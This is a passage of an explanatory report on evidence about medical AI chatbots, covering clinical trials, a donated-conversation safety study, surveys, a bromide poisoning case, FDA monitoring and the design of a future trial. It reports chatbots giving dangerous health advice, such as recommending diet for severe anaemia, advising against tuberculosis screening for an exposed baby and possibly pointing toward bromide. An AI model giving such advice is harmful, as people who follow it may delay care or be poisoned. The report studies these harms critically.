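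This comparison is hard to interpret. Clinicians could read AMIE's list before they saw the patient, so some of their diagnoses may have come from it. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and AMIE may have been marked correct for agreeing with a clinician it had influenced. AMIE was also at a disadvantage because it couldn't examine patients or read their medical records. Every patient used AMIE, so the study can't show whether it helped them.

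Under DECIDE-AI, a comparison group is optional at this early stage. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* has since announced a larger test with the US health care provider Included Health.

### What zero stops can rule out

A run of chats with no safety stops is reassuring, but 98 patients are too few to detect a rare problem. If a fraction p of all chats would need stopping, the chance of seeing none in n chats is:

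> (1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before a clean run had less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting the probability of a clean run to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3 ÷ n, which is why they call this the rule of three. For 98 patients, that is about 3%. Counting all 100 completed chats makes almost no difference.

| True rate of chats that need stopping | Chance of seeing none in 98 |
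|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% |
| 3 in 100 | 5% |
| 5 in 100 | Under 1% |

The study is therefore good evidence against a rate of 5% but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 1,000. Researchers would need about 3,000 chats without a stop to rule out a rate of one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to rule out one in 10,000.

Even the 3% figure is favorable to AMIE, because it combines results from two underlying models. After 50 chats, Brodeur and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. They expected only a minimal loss of performance. But if the two models are counted separately, each had about 50 clean chats, and the rule of three allows a rate of up to 6% for each.

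The count of stopped chats also leaves out three occasions when supervising doctors spoke up without ending the chat. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Three in 100 is compatible with a true rate of 0.6% to 8.5%. As far as the study shows, none of these patients came to harm, but someone using a chatbot alone at home would have had no doctor to add the missing advice.

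### Chatbots before a hospital consultation in China

Patients also used a chatbot themselves in a large randomised trial at two hospitals in western China. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's history, suggests up to three diagnoses with evidence for and against each, and writes a referral report for the specialist. The researchers recruited people from waiting rooms and randomly assigned them to use PreA alone, use it with a staff member's help, or go straight to the doctor. The analysis included 2,069 people and 111 specialists. The team included employees of the technology company Tencent, although PreA used an OpenAI model.

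| Outcome | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Patients' rating of ease of communication (out of 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Doctors' rating of the report's value (out of 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |

Help from staff made no significant difference, which suggests that most of these patients could use the chatbot on their own. The doctors' ratings are less impressive because the report in the comparison group contained only the patient's age and sex, and almost any summary would have been more useful than that. Patients also spent about three and a half minutes talking to PreA, which increased their total time in conversation, though they would have spent some of that time waiting anyway.

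Shorter consultations help a crowded hospital, but they are not a health outcome. A doctor could finish sooner because the history was already complete, or because the report discouraged further questions. Tao and colleagues checked for the second possibility by comparing doctors' notes across the groups and found no systematic difference. They did not report a count of harms or follow patients to see whether they recovered.

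A related Chinese trial, reported by Li, Li and colleagues (2026) in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, tested whether short training videos helped people use a chatbot. It randomised 2,113 people, and the videos did help. Trained users scored 2.95 for awareness of their health needs, against 2.34 for the others. Both groups used the chatbot, so the trial did not compare it with usual care. The researchers had wanted a usual-care group, but there were too few primary care doctors, and those available were reluctant to have their consultations recorded.

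Li and colleagues also report that all of the chatbot's replies were safe and free of invented information. By the rule of three, 2,113 conversations without a problem would put the rate of unsafe ones below about 0.14%. But this limit holds only if the checks caught every problem, which is doubtful given a perfect score over more than 21,000 turns of conversation.

### Clinicians as the users in Kenya

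Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of academic training see most of the patients. Its AI Consult tool runs on GPT-4o and checks the officer's notes during a visit. A green mark means no concern, a yellow mark means the tool has advice, and a red mark opens a warning that the officer must read before continuing. In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to get feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

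Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits, comparing those to officers who had the tool with those to officers who didn't. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of those in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

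A randomised trial followed at the same network. The global health organisation PATH (2025) announced it as a phase 3 trial. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

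Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI while the adjusted odds were lower, which is another reason not to conclude that AI helped. A large effect in either direction is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

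The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that they had too few patients to detect rare harms. Simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to find modest differences in events such as death or a hospital stay. The team considered extending the trial but decided against it.

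Officers with AI had higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, features this result in its headline and lists the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research as a supporter. Better notes are useful, but in both this trial and the earlier study, reviewers who judged care from written records may partly have been rewarding good record-keeping.

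The red warnings may help explain why patients did no better. Experts reviewed 1,000 of them and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's choice unjustified in 716 cases, most of which must have involved sound advice that the officer did not fully follow. Members of the public in the Oxford experiment, who had no clinical training, also failed to use many of the right answers they were given.

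In *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier-stage evaluation of a newborn-care tool at two public health facilities in Kenya. They used DECIDE-AI to guide the evaluation, and the tool's users were again clinicians.

### Chatbots as treatment

Therabot is a chatbot built to treat mental health conditions through conversation. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition* reports that more than 70 specialists helped refine it over 100,000 hours. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues published a randomised trial of it in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The trial had 210 participants, according to *The Digital Mirror*, all with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. One group used Therabot for four weeks while the other stayed on a waiting list.

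Eating disorder symptoms fell more in the Therabot group, both at four weeks and at the eight-week follow-up. This result is more about prevention than treatment because, as *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out, the participants in this subgroup were at high risk but did not have an established eating disorder. Staff monitored every reply from Therabot and contacted participants if a reply was inappropriate or raised an immediate safety concern.

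Therabot clearly had an intended use, with named conditions and symptoms to measure, and the trial was a live prospective comparison. The trial's weakness is that people on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing yet, so the difference between the groups could come from Therabot's methods, from the attention, or from expecting to feel better. The eating disorder review recommends comparing chatbots with another active treatment.

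In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, 160 US adults used one of two versions of a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks. One version included generative AI and the other followed fixed rules. The trial was double-blind, which was possible only because both groups used a chatbot.

### The one trial of ordinary ChatGPT

Only one published trial, a small pilot about mood, appears to have randomised people to use an unmodified general assistant in daily life and then measured their health. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 60 adults to the ordinary ChatGPT app, 44 to a therapy chatbot called ChatMind and 43 to no chatbot. They asked the ChatGPT group to talk to the app three times a week for three weeks about whatever was bothering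 them. None of the participants was receiving psychiatric treatment.

On a 27-point depression scale, scores fell by 2.47 points more in the ChatGPT group than in the group with no chatbot. ChatMind users had a similar result, and neither chatbot did significantly better than the other. The difference for ChatGPT was statistically significant (P = 0.02), but there are good reasons for caution:

- The researchers had not planned the comparison between ChatGPT and no chatbot in advance. They made it on four scales without correcting for the number of tests, and a simple correction would raise the P value to about 0.08.
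- ChatGPT made no significant difference on a second depression scale, or to anxiety or well-being.
- Patients usually need a change of about 3.3 points on the main scale to notice a benefit.
- Only 36 of the 60 people in the ChatGPT group completed the final survey.

The trial also shows how little control researchers have over a consumer product. ChatGPT started each user on GPT-4o and switched them to a smaller model once they reached a message limit. The researchers relied on ChatGPT's own safety features and asked participants to confirm each week that they had done their sessions, but could not tell how long the conversations lasted. They report no safety incidents, but they did not review the conversations, so they could have missed a dangerous reply that nobody complained about.

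On the more common question of whether to see a doctor, there seems to be no published randomised trial in which people with new symptoms used a general assistant to decide where to seek care and researchers then measured their health outcomes. The registered trials in Wuhan and Lahore use ordinary models, but their participants judge written cases.

### The studies against the six requirements

| Requirement | AMIE | PreA | AI Consult, 2025 study | AI Consult, randomised trial | ChatGPT mood pilot |
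|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Met | Met | Met | Met | Partly met: loosely defined, and chosen by the researchers |
| Version and access | Partly met: model changed halfway, prompts withheld | Partly met: frozen, but model name unclear | Mostly met: prompts published, tool revised early on | Met: dated model and settings | Partly met: two models, switched by the app |
| Inputs | Mostly met | Mostly met | Met | Met | Unmet: no account of what users wrote |
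| Human–AI interaction | Mostly met | Mostly met | Met | Met | Partly met: sessions confirmed by users |
| Errors and harms | Partly met: stops and corrections, but few patients | Partly met: disagreements with doctors, but no count of harms | Met | Met | Partly met: incidents only |
| Live prospective comparison | Partly met: no comparison group | Met, but not for health | Met | Met | Met, but very small |

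The randomised Kenyan trial has the best record of the model used. Agweyu and colleagues identify it as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and give its settings, which few trials of generative AI do. PreA's developers call their model "GPT-4.0 mini", which is not the usual name of any OpenAI model and probably means GPT-4o mini.

### How far the results carry over

These systems used ordinary models. AMIE used Gemini with no extra medical training, and AI Consult used the same family of models as one of the chatbots in the Oxford experiment. The systems differed from general chatbots in their instructions, the choice of patients and the presence of people ready to step in.

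AMIE's instructions took it through a fixed series of steps. It asked about the main complaint, chose further questions to fill gaps, and summarised what it had understood so that the patient could correct it before it suggested a diagnosis. Many of the Oxford conversations went wrong because nobody asked for a missing fact, so AMIE's results are a good reason to think that better questioning would help general assistants too. But the Boston patients were easier to interview than the general public. They had a computer, spoke English and were willing to take part, and 55% reported high health literacy.

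The study's narrow scope also excluded the hardest cases. The team withdrew two patients who had passed screening but turned out, after they began talking to AMIE, to have a pregnancy-related or mental health problem. General assistants routinely get questions about such problems. Clinic staff had also screened out emergencies, so the study can't show how AMIE would handle one, and its results don't ease concerns about the under-triage in the ChatGPT Health tests.

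Supervision is the hardest condition to reproduce. A doctor watched every minute of AMIE's chats, and in Kenya the model's advice went through a clinical officer before reaching the patient. Brodeur and colleagues describe a lighter form of supervision for Mo, a chatbot from the company Alan, in which a physician rates each reply within 15 minutes. That might work for a health service with a limited number of patients, but not at ChatGPT's scale.

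Patients in the AMIE and PreA studies had also decided to see a doctor already. Only two people who completed a chat with AMIE missed their appointment, one because she was outside Massachusetts on the day of a video visit and the other because the symptoms had gone away. Both later saw their doctor, and neither had been harmed. Users of general assistants often have no appointment, and some are asking whether to make one.

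## How are harms found once a chatbot is in public use?

Investigators who follow CONSORT-AI item 19 and DECIDE-AI items 6 and 13 define what counts as an error, look for errors during the study, count them and trace their causes. They can do this because they know who the participants are. The researchers who tested AI Consult in Kenya, for example, could follow each patient for 14 days and have independent reviewers examine the serious adverse events.

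Nobody follows the users of a public chatbot in this way. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT about a swollen leg, read the answer and close the app. The company may have a record of the conversation, but it doesn't normally know whether the person saw a doctor or turned out to have a blood clot. A doctor who later treats the clot may never hear about the conversation.

*Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, a study of a chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease, reports that systematic reviews consistently describe the lack of assessment after release as a critical gap. The researchers screened more than 3,700 records for the study in August 2026.

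### Real conversations from four countries

Researchers outside the AI companies rarely see what people ask chatbots about their health. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid users to donate their conversations. Between December 2025 and February 2026, they recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants exported their whole ChatGPT history and gave their age and gender. Before the upload, a script on each participant's computer removed names, email addresses and similar details.

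The donated histories contained 202,590 conversations, some from as early as December 2022. Of these, 15,555 conversations from 754 people were about health.

A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, then rated each of ChatGPT's replies on how likely it was to cause harm, how severe the harm could be, and how good its safeguards were, such as warnings and referrals to a doctor. It then gave each reply an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The researchers labelled a conversation high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or less.

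By this measure, between 21% and 26% of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. The type of question made a large difference:

| Type of question | High-risk conversations (range across the four countries) |
|---|---|
| Managing a condition, including medication | 40–48% |
| Symptoms and test results | 33–40% |
| Emotional wellbeing | 23–34% |
| General health information | 8–12% |

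In one high-risk conversation, ChatGPT recommended diet and exercise to someone whose severe anaemia needed urgent care. In another, it advised against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease.

Only 4% to 6% of conversations got the lowest score, and the most common score was 7. The scoring rule also makes long conversations more likely to be rated high-risk, because one bad reply out of 20 is enough. The share of individual replies that were high-risk is therefore probably lower than the figures in the table.

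The researchers then scored the replies again, taking into account what was known about each user. A second model used each person's earlier conversations to build a profile of lasting facts, such as chronic illnesses and family circumstances, and Gemini used the profile to judge whether each reply was safe for that person. This was possible for 5,657 conversations from 427 people. The share rated high-risk rose from 29% to 45%, and about a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk were now rated high-risk.

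Scores for fitness advice changed the most. The score for a recommendation to do heavy strength exercises fell from 6 to 1 because the user had once had surgery on the small intestine, which made a hernia more likely.

Some of this increase may come from the second round's instructions, which told the judge to go through the user's vulnerabilities one by one and allowed it to take off an extra point for very vulnerable people. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that the separate ratings for likelihood, severity and safeguards also got worse, although their scales had not changed. But the same judge gave those ratings after reading the same profile, so this only partly answers the objection. ChatGPT may also have had no access to the earlier conversations when it replied. The result is therefore a better guide to what a chatbot with a full memory could avoid than to how often ChatGPT ignored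 information it had.

In all four countries, the high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Among 240 people who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about health, the share was 19.0% with GPT-5 and 27.8% with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 did better in India and Nigeria, but that result is based on few conversations. The researchers can't fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of when people used it, and they claim only that risk did not fall as ChatGPT improved. Longer conversations could also have contributed to the rise because of the scoring rule. The data end in February 2026.

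### Why a high-risk answer is not an observed harm

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella measured risk, and they had no information about anyone's health after the conversation. Several things have to happen before a bad answer hurts someone:

> people harmed = conversations × share that are high-risk × share of users who follow the advice × share of those who come to harm

The study estimates only the second term on the right, so its results are compatible with very different guesses about how many people are harmed. Suppose 350 of 1,000 conversations about symptoms are high-risk. If one user in ten follows the advice and one in 100 of those comes to harm, the expected number of people harmed is 0.35. If half follow it and one in ten of those comes to harm, the expected number is 17.5, or 50 times as many.

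The estimate of the second term is also uncertain. No panel of clinicians checked the scores. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in every one, such as a missing referral or an unsafe dose. This is some evidence that the judge was not flagging harmless replies, but the researcher's review was not an independent rating, and nobody measured how many dangerous replies the judge missed. The participants were also paid volunteers who were comfortable online, so the rates don't describe whole countries.

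*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review from October 2026, found far more studies of the content of AI answers than of clinical harm. None of the studies it covers established how often wrong advice leads to events such as delayed treatment or a hospital stay.

### Visits that people skipped

Surveys can measure what people did with the advice. The best known is the late 2025 survey by West Health and Gallup, and West Health's original release is *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026). According to West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, they asked whether, in the past 30 days, people had not seen a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of what AI had told them. The sample for this question was 2,407 people, and 14% of recent users answered yes.

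West Health projects this 14% to about 14 million US adults. But according to its release, just over 66 million adults have used AI for health, and 14% of that is about 9 million. The projection seems to be based on a wider group of users, but West Health doesn't explain the difference in the release, so the percentage is safer to quote than the total.

A skipped visit isn't necessarily harmful, since some complaints don't need a doctor. Cost can also affect the decision to skip one. Among recent users, 27% had turned to AI partly because they didn't want to pay for a visit, and 14% partly because they couldn't. The question was about visits that people would otherwise have made, but respondents who were short of money may find it hard to say how much the chatbot contributed to their decision.

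In the same survey, 11% of recent users reported receiving AI advice they believed was unsafe. Some of them may have been wrong, and other users may have received dangerous advice without noticing. The survey also can't include anyone who died or became too ill to answer.

### A case of bromide poisoning

Doctors sometimes discover a harm when the patient comes to hospital. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He grew more paranoid, began to hallucinate and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

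A man who had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3 mg. He recovered over a three-week hospital stay.

The case report gives strong evidence of bromide poisoning, since a blood test confirmed it and the man improved once he stopped taking bromide and received treatment. The evidence about ChatGPT's role is much weaker, because the doctors had no record of the conversation and could only infer from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They suspect that ChatGPT had suggested bromide for another purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, it included bromide in its reply and said that context mattered,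 but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. This test makes the man's account plausible but doesn't confirm what he read.

The doctors also can't know whether he would have found bromide some other way, since he had already decided on the experiment. A single case can't show how common such poisonings are, but it gives doctors a reason to ask patients about chatbots and gives developers a specific question to test on newer models.

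Lawsuits are another source of cases. A Florida man alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening clot in his lungs, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy who died allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. These are allegations, but a court can order a company to produce the conversations, whereas the doctors in the bromide case never saw their patient's.

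### What surveillance would need

Each source of evidence covers a different part of the path from advice to harm.

| Source | Advice | What the user did | Health outcome | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated conversations | Known | Mostly unknown | Unknown | Known, but volunteers |
| West Health survey | Unknown | Reported by the user | Unknown | Known |
| Bromide case | Partly reconstructed | Reported by the patient | Known | Unknown |
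| Kenyan trial of AI Consult | Known | Known | Known | Known |

Pharmacovigilance is the continuing collection and analysis of reports of suspected side effects after a drug goes on sale. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that health advice from language models has nothing comparable.

Estimating how often a harm occurs first requires a count of users. Twenty reported overdoses after advice about doses would be a rate of one in 1,000 if 20,000 people had asked for that advice, and one in a million if 20 million had. OpenAI's weekly total covers every kind of health question, so it can't be used to calculate the rate for one kind. Developers would need to publish totals for each type of question and each version of the model.

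People would also need somewhere to report problems. At present, many cases reach the public through the press. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of news coverage, found 71 articles about 36 cases, so counting articles would roughly double the total. Journalists also choose dramatic stories, and few of the reports rest on verified clinical data. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that accepts submissions from anyone, includes the bromide case, but voluntary reports can't establish how often harm occurs.

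A report button inside the app would help, but only with mistakes that users notice. Hospitals could catch others by asking patients about their chatbot use. In the bromide case, the man at first reported taking no medications or supplements, and he mentioned ChatGPT only after treatment had begun to work.

Linking conversations to health outcomes would be harder. A developer could ask users for permission to contact them a week later, or to check the medical records some have already connected to ChatGPT. The developer would also need to estimate how many heart attacks to expect among people who ask about chest pain, because some will have one whatever the chatbot tells them. Only a higher number would suggest that the advice was doing harm.

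Investigators would need the conversations themselves to trace the cause of an error, and these are among the most private things people write. The four-country study offers a workable model, since participants chose to donate their conversations, the script removed identifying details before anything left their computers, and the study needed no help from OpenAI. But volunteers are not typical users, and people who have died can't donate. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that using profiles to make answers safer could enable surveillance of users. They suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire or remain under the user's control.

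### Counting benefits as well

A system that recorded only harms could make a useful chatbot look dangerous. If a chatbot persuaded ten people with chest pain to call an ambulance and reassured one who should have called, a harm register would record only the last case. Lawsuits also leave out benefits, such as a disease caught early with a chatbot's help.

In the West Health survey, 46% of people who had used AI for health felt more confident talking to a provider as a result, 22% said it had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. Raynes and Maese suggest that such use could make appointments more focused. These benefits are as unverified as the harms, since a test that a patient considers unnecessary may have been a good idea.

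The four-country study is one-sided in this way. Its judge scored safety but not usefulness, so a chatbot that sent everyone to a doctor would have scored well. Where the nearest doctor is hours away, that advice could be rated safe but be little help to the person asking.

### What developers and regulators do now

OpenAI publishes usage totals and benchmark results, and it promoted ChatGPT Health as built with physicians, but none of this shows what happened to people after they used the chatbot. Developers may investigate complaints privately, but outsiders can't see or assess those investigations. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that when a reporter asked OpenAI about the bromide case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's service terms.

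In the United States, a manufacturer must tell the FDA when its medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. A chatbot company has this duty only if its chatbot counts as a medical device.

The FDA's August discussion paper contains several ideas for monitoring devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists repeating benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for a decline in performance. The agency also asks how manufacturers should detect changes that another company makes to the underlying model, and how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians and health institutions.

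These measures would detect a decline in the quality of a model's answers but would not, on their own, identify a patient who had followed a bad answer. A clinician who reads a sample of replies has better medical knowledge than the judge in the four-country study, but no more information about what happened after the reply.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has suggested this trade-off for other devices but has been reluctant to adopt it, and that it may need new legal powers to carry out the monitoring proposals. The trade-off would serve the public poorly if the monitoring measured only the quality of answers, because the most important uncertainty is what happens to the people who act on them.

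## What would a trial of a general assistant have to look like?

A trial could test the narrow use described earlier, in which adults in England with a new physical symptom ask an assistant how urgently to seek care. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest precedent, an experiment at a large public hospital in China. Over a month and more than 10,000 outpatient visits, the researchers offered randomly chosen patients a free chatbot before the appointment, then used the hospital's records to see what care each patient received. Those patients had already decided to see a doctor, so a trial of the decision itself would have to reach people at home, before they had contacted anyone.

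### The trial on paper

1. Family doctors' practices invite adults to enrol while they are well.
2. When participants get a new symptom, they open the trial's web page. It first lists the signs that mean calling an ambulance at once.
3. They record what they would do if they had to decide now.
4. A computer assigns them by chance. Half get a link to the assistant and encouragement to describe the symptom to it. The other half get a message of the same length telling them to do whatever they normally would.
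5. Everyone records a decision: emergency care now, care the same day, an appointment within two weeks, or self-care.
6. The next day, a clinician who doesn't know which group they were in phones them, takes a standard history and judges how urgently they should have sought care.
7. After 14 days, the team asks what they did and checks their medical records.

The trial has to enroll people while they are well, which is slow, because no clinic has a list of people who feel ill and haven't called yet. Assigning participants to a group only when a symptom appears keeps those who stay healthy out of the analysis. The team can use the question in step 3 to measure how often the assistant changes someone's mind.

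Phoning participants within the hour would let the team reverse dangerous decisions, but the trial could then no longer measure the effects of bad advice. Phoning the next day would leave people to act on those decisions. If an ethics committee objected, the team could answer that these people would have decided at home anyway, without the warning page or the call. That answer is weaker for anyone who used a chatbot only because the trial encouraged it, which is a good reason to run a small, closely watched study first.

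The warning page also has a drawback, because it removes some textbook emergencies from the trial. The trial would then test the assistant mainly on less obvious ones, such as the worsening asthma that ChatGPT Health misjudged.

### The assistant keeps changing

During a trial, the company behind a consumer chatbot may replace the model, rewrite its hidden instructions or alter its memory and search features without announcing it. The instructions alone can change the result. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared three chatbots in Google's health app that ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in their instructions. One had few instructions beyond keeping to health topics and not giving medical advice. The other two took patients through set steps to prepare for an appointment.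 In the survey afterwards, users felt prepared after 74% of conversations with the structured chatbots and 57% with the plain one.

The trial team would have to keep both the model and its instructions the same throughout. The assistant would start with no memory of any participant, so that two people with the same symptom used the same assistant. Starting without memory makes the test less realistic, since an assistant that already had a record of someone's heart condition might give better advice.

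Web search is harder to control. A frozen model can still give a different answer when a web page changes, so the team would have to save every page the assistant retrieved. The team would not need to correct for random variation in the answers, because a real user also gets only one answer. After the trial, the team could submit each opening message another ten times to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

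The simplest way to handle updates is to pin one version until the trial ends. Developers offer dated versions of some models through a direct software connection, so the team could build its own app around one, as long as the company promised not to withdraw it. Google kept the same model throughout its trial, from November 2025 to May 2026. By the time Tan and colleagues reported the results in October, other researchers had already tested Gemini 3.7 Flash. Pinning gives the clearest result, but it may be for a version that most people no longer use.

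A protocol can instead specify in advance which changes to the assistant are allowed. If random assignment continues through an update, the comparison between the groups stays fair. But the result becomes an average over two versions, one of which might have helped people while the other misled them.

A continuing trial, which drug researchers call a platform trial, has no fixed end. The team adds each new version of the assistant as a new group, retires the old ones, and compares each version's users only with people who entered the comparison group during the same months. This keeps the results most relevant to current users. But every version needs enough participants, and somebody has to fund the trial for as long as companies keep releasing models.

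Planned changes seem the best compromise for a first trial. The team could refine the assistant's instructions during the small early study, then keep them unchanged, and allow one change of model on a set date.

### What the FDA's change plans offer

US regulators already have a system for planned changes. A company that significantly changes an authorised medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application and then make the listed changes without returning each time. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

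- **Description of modifications.** The company lists what it will change and how often, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every user will get the same ones.
- **Modification protocol.** For each change, the company sets out the data it will use, how it will retrain the model, the tests the new version has to pass, and how it will release the update and inform users.
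- **Impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, describes the same three parts in the version that the agency issued in August 2025.

These plans suit modest changes. The FDA recommends that they cover a limited number of specific modifications that the company can test, such as retraining on more data of the same kind or accepting images from another make of scanner. The device has to keep the same intended use. A company that departs from its plan will probably need a new application, and selling the changed device without one may break the law.

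This system is poorly suited to replacing a general model with its successor, because even the developer can't list in advance everything that will change. The plans are also available only for devices that the FDA authorises, which excludes a chatbot sold as something other than a medical device.

A trial team could still borrow the structure. Its protocol might let in a new model only if it did at least as well as the old one on a sealed set of written emergency cases and also passed a test with a few hundred volunteers. The test with volunteers would be needed because, in the Oxford experiment, the models' own scores were a poor guide to how well people did when using them.

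### When the comparison group has chatbots too

Chatbots are free, so many people in the comparison group would use one. Advisory Board (2026) cites a figure that three in five US adults had used AI for their health or health care in the past three months. Other surveys put health use closer to a quarter or a third, which would still blur a simple comparison between the groups.

The team could forbid people in the comparison group to use chatbots, but it could not easily check whether they complied. A ban would also make the result less useful, because search engines now write AI answers too and few people would face such a ban in ordinary life. If the trial keeps its assistant at one version, people in the comparison group might be using a newer and better one.

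In a randomised encouragement trial, everyone can use the product, but investigators encourage only a randomly chosen group to use it. The trial works as long as that group uses the product more than the other does. *Developing a Digital Marketplace for Family Planning* describes a pilot of this kind in Bungoma County, Kenya. The service was open to everyone in the county, so the researchers could not withhold it from a comparison group. Instead, they sent text message invitations to half of the 112 women in the pilot.

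Encouraging people to use a service can take a lot of work. In *Impact of Patient-Clinical Team Secure Messaging on Communication Patterns and Patient Experience*, Shimada, Zocchi and colleagues (2020) tried to persuade US veterans to message their doctors online. They mailed leaflets and a mousepad printed with instructions, sent messages from the veterans' own care teams, and phoned those who still hadn't tried it. After nine months, 17.0% of the encouraged group had sent a message, compared with 6.7% of the rest.

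The main analysis compares everyone as assigned, whether or not they used the product. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* explains that this measures the effect of the intention to provide something, which is different from the effect of receiving it. To estimate the second effect, investigators divide:

> effect of using the assistant = difference in outcomes between the groups ÷ difference in use between the groups

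In the Chinese hospital, 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it. The share of patients with a prescription was 4.6 percentage points lower among those with access than among those without. Dividing 4.6 by 0.17 gives a reduction of 27 points among users.

The division is valid only if encouragement affects people solely through their use of the assistant. If the invitation itself made people take a symptom more seriously, the result would wrongly count that as an effect of the assistant. Sending the comparison group a message of the same length reduces this risk.

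The estimate also applies only to people who use a chatbot because they were encouraged to. It leaves out those who would never use one and those who already ask one about every symptom, who are the most exposed to its mistakes. A company could study regular users by randomly assigning them to its ordinary assistant or to one that asks more questions before answering, much as Google did with its instructions. Most would use whichever version they got, so the trial could be far smaller. It would show which version was better, though both might be worse than no chatbot.

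### How many people the trial would need

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect that really exists. Investigators usually aim for 80%, and accept a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none. For two equal groups and a yes-or-no outcome, an approximate formula is:

> people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions with the outcome in each group, and 7.85 follows from the 80% and the 5%. In the Oxford experiment, 43% of decisions about where to seek care were right. To detect a rise to 50%, the team would need:

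> 7.85 × [0.43 × 0.57 + 0.50 × 0.50] ÷ 0.07² ≈ 790 people per group

This assumes that everyone in one group uses the assistant and nobody in the other does. Suppose instead that encouragement raises use from 50% to 80%. Only 30 people in 100 then use the assistant because they were encouraged to, so the seven-point effect shrinks to 2.1 points. The number of people needed grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.3², or about 11, to roughly 8,800 per group.

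| Effect to detect | Use of the assistant in the two groups | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions rise from 43% to 50% | 0% and 100% | 790 |
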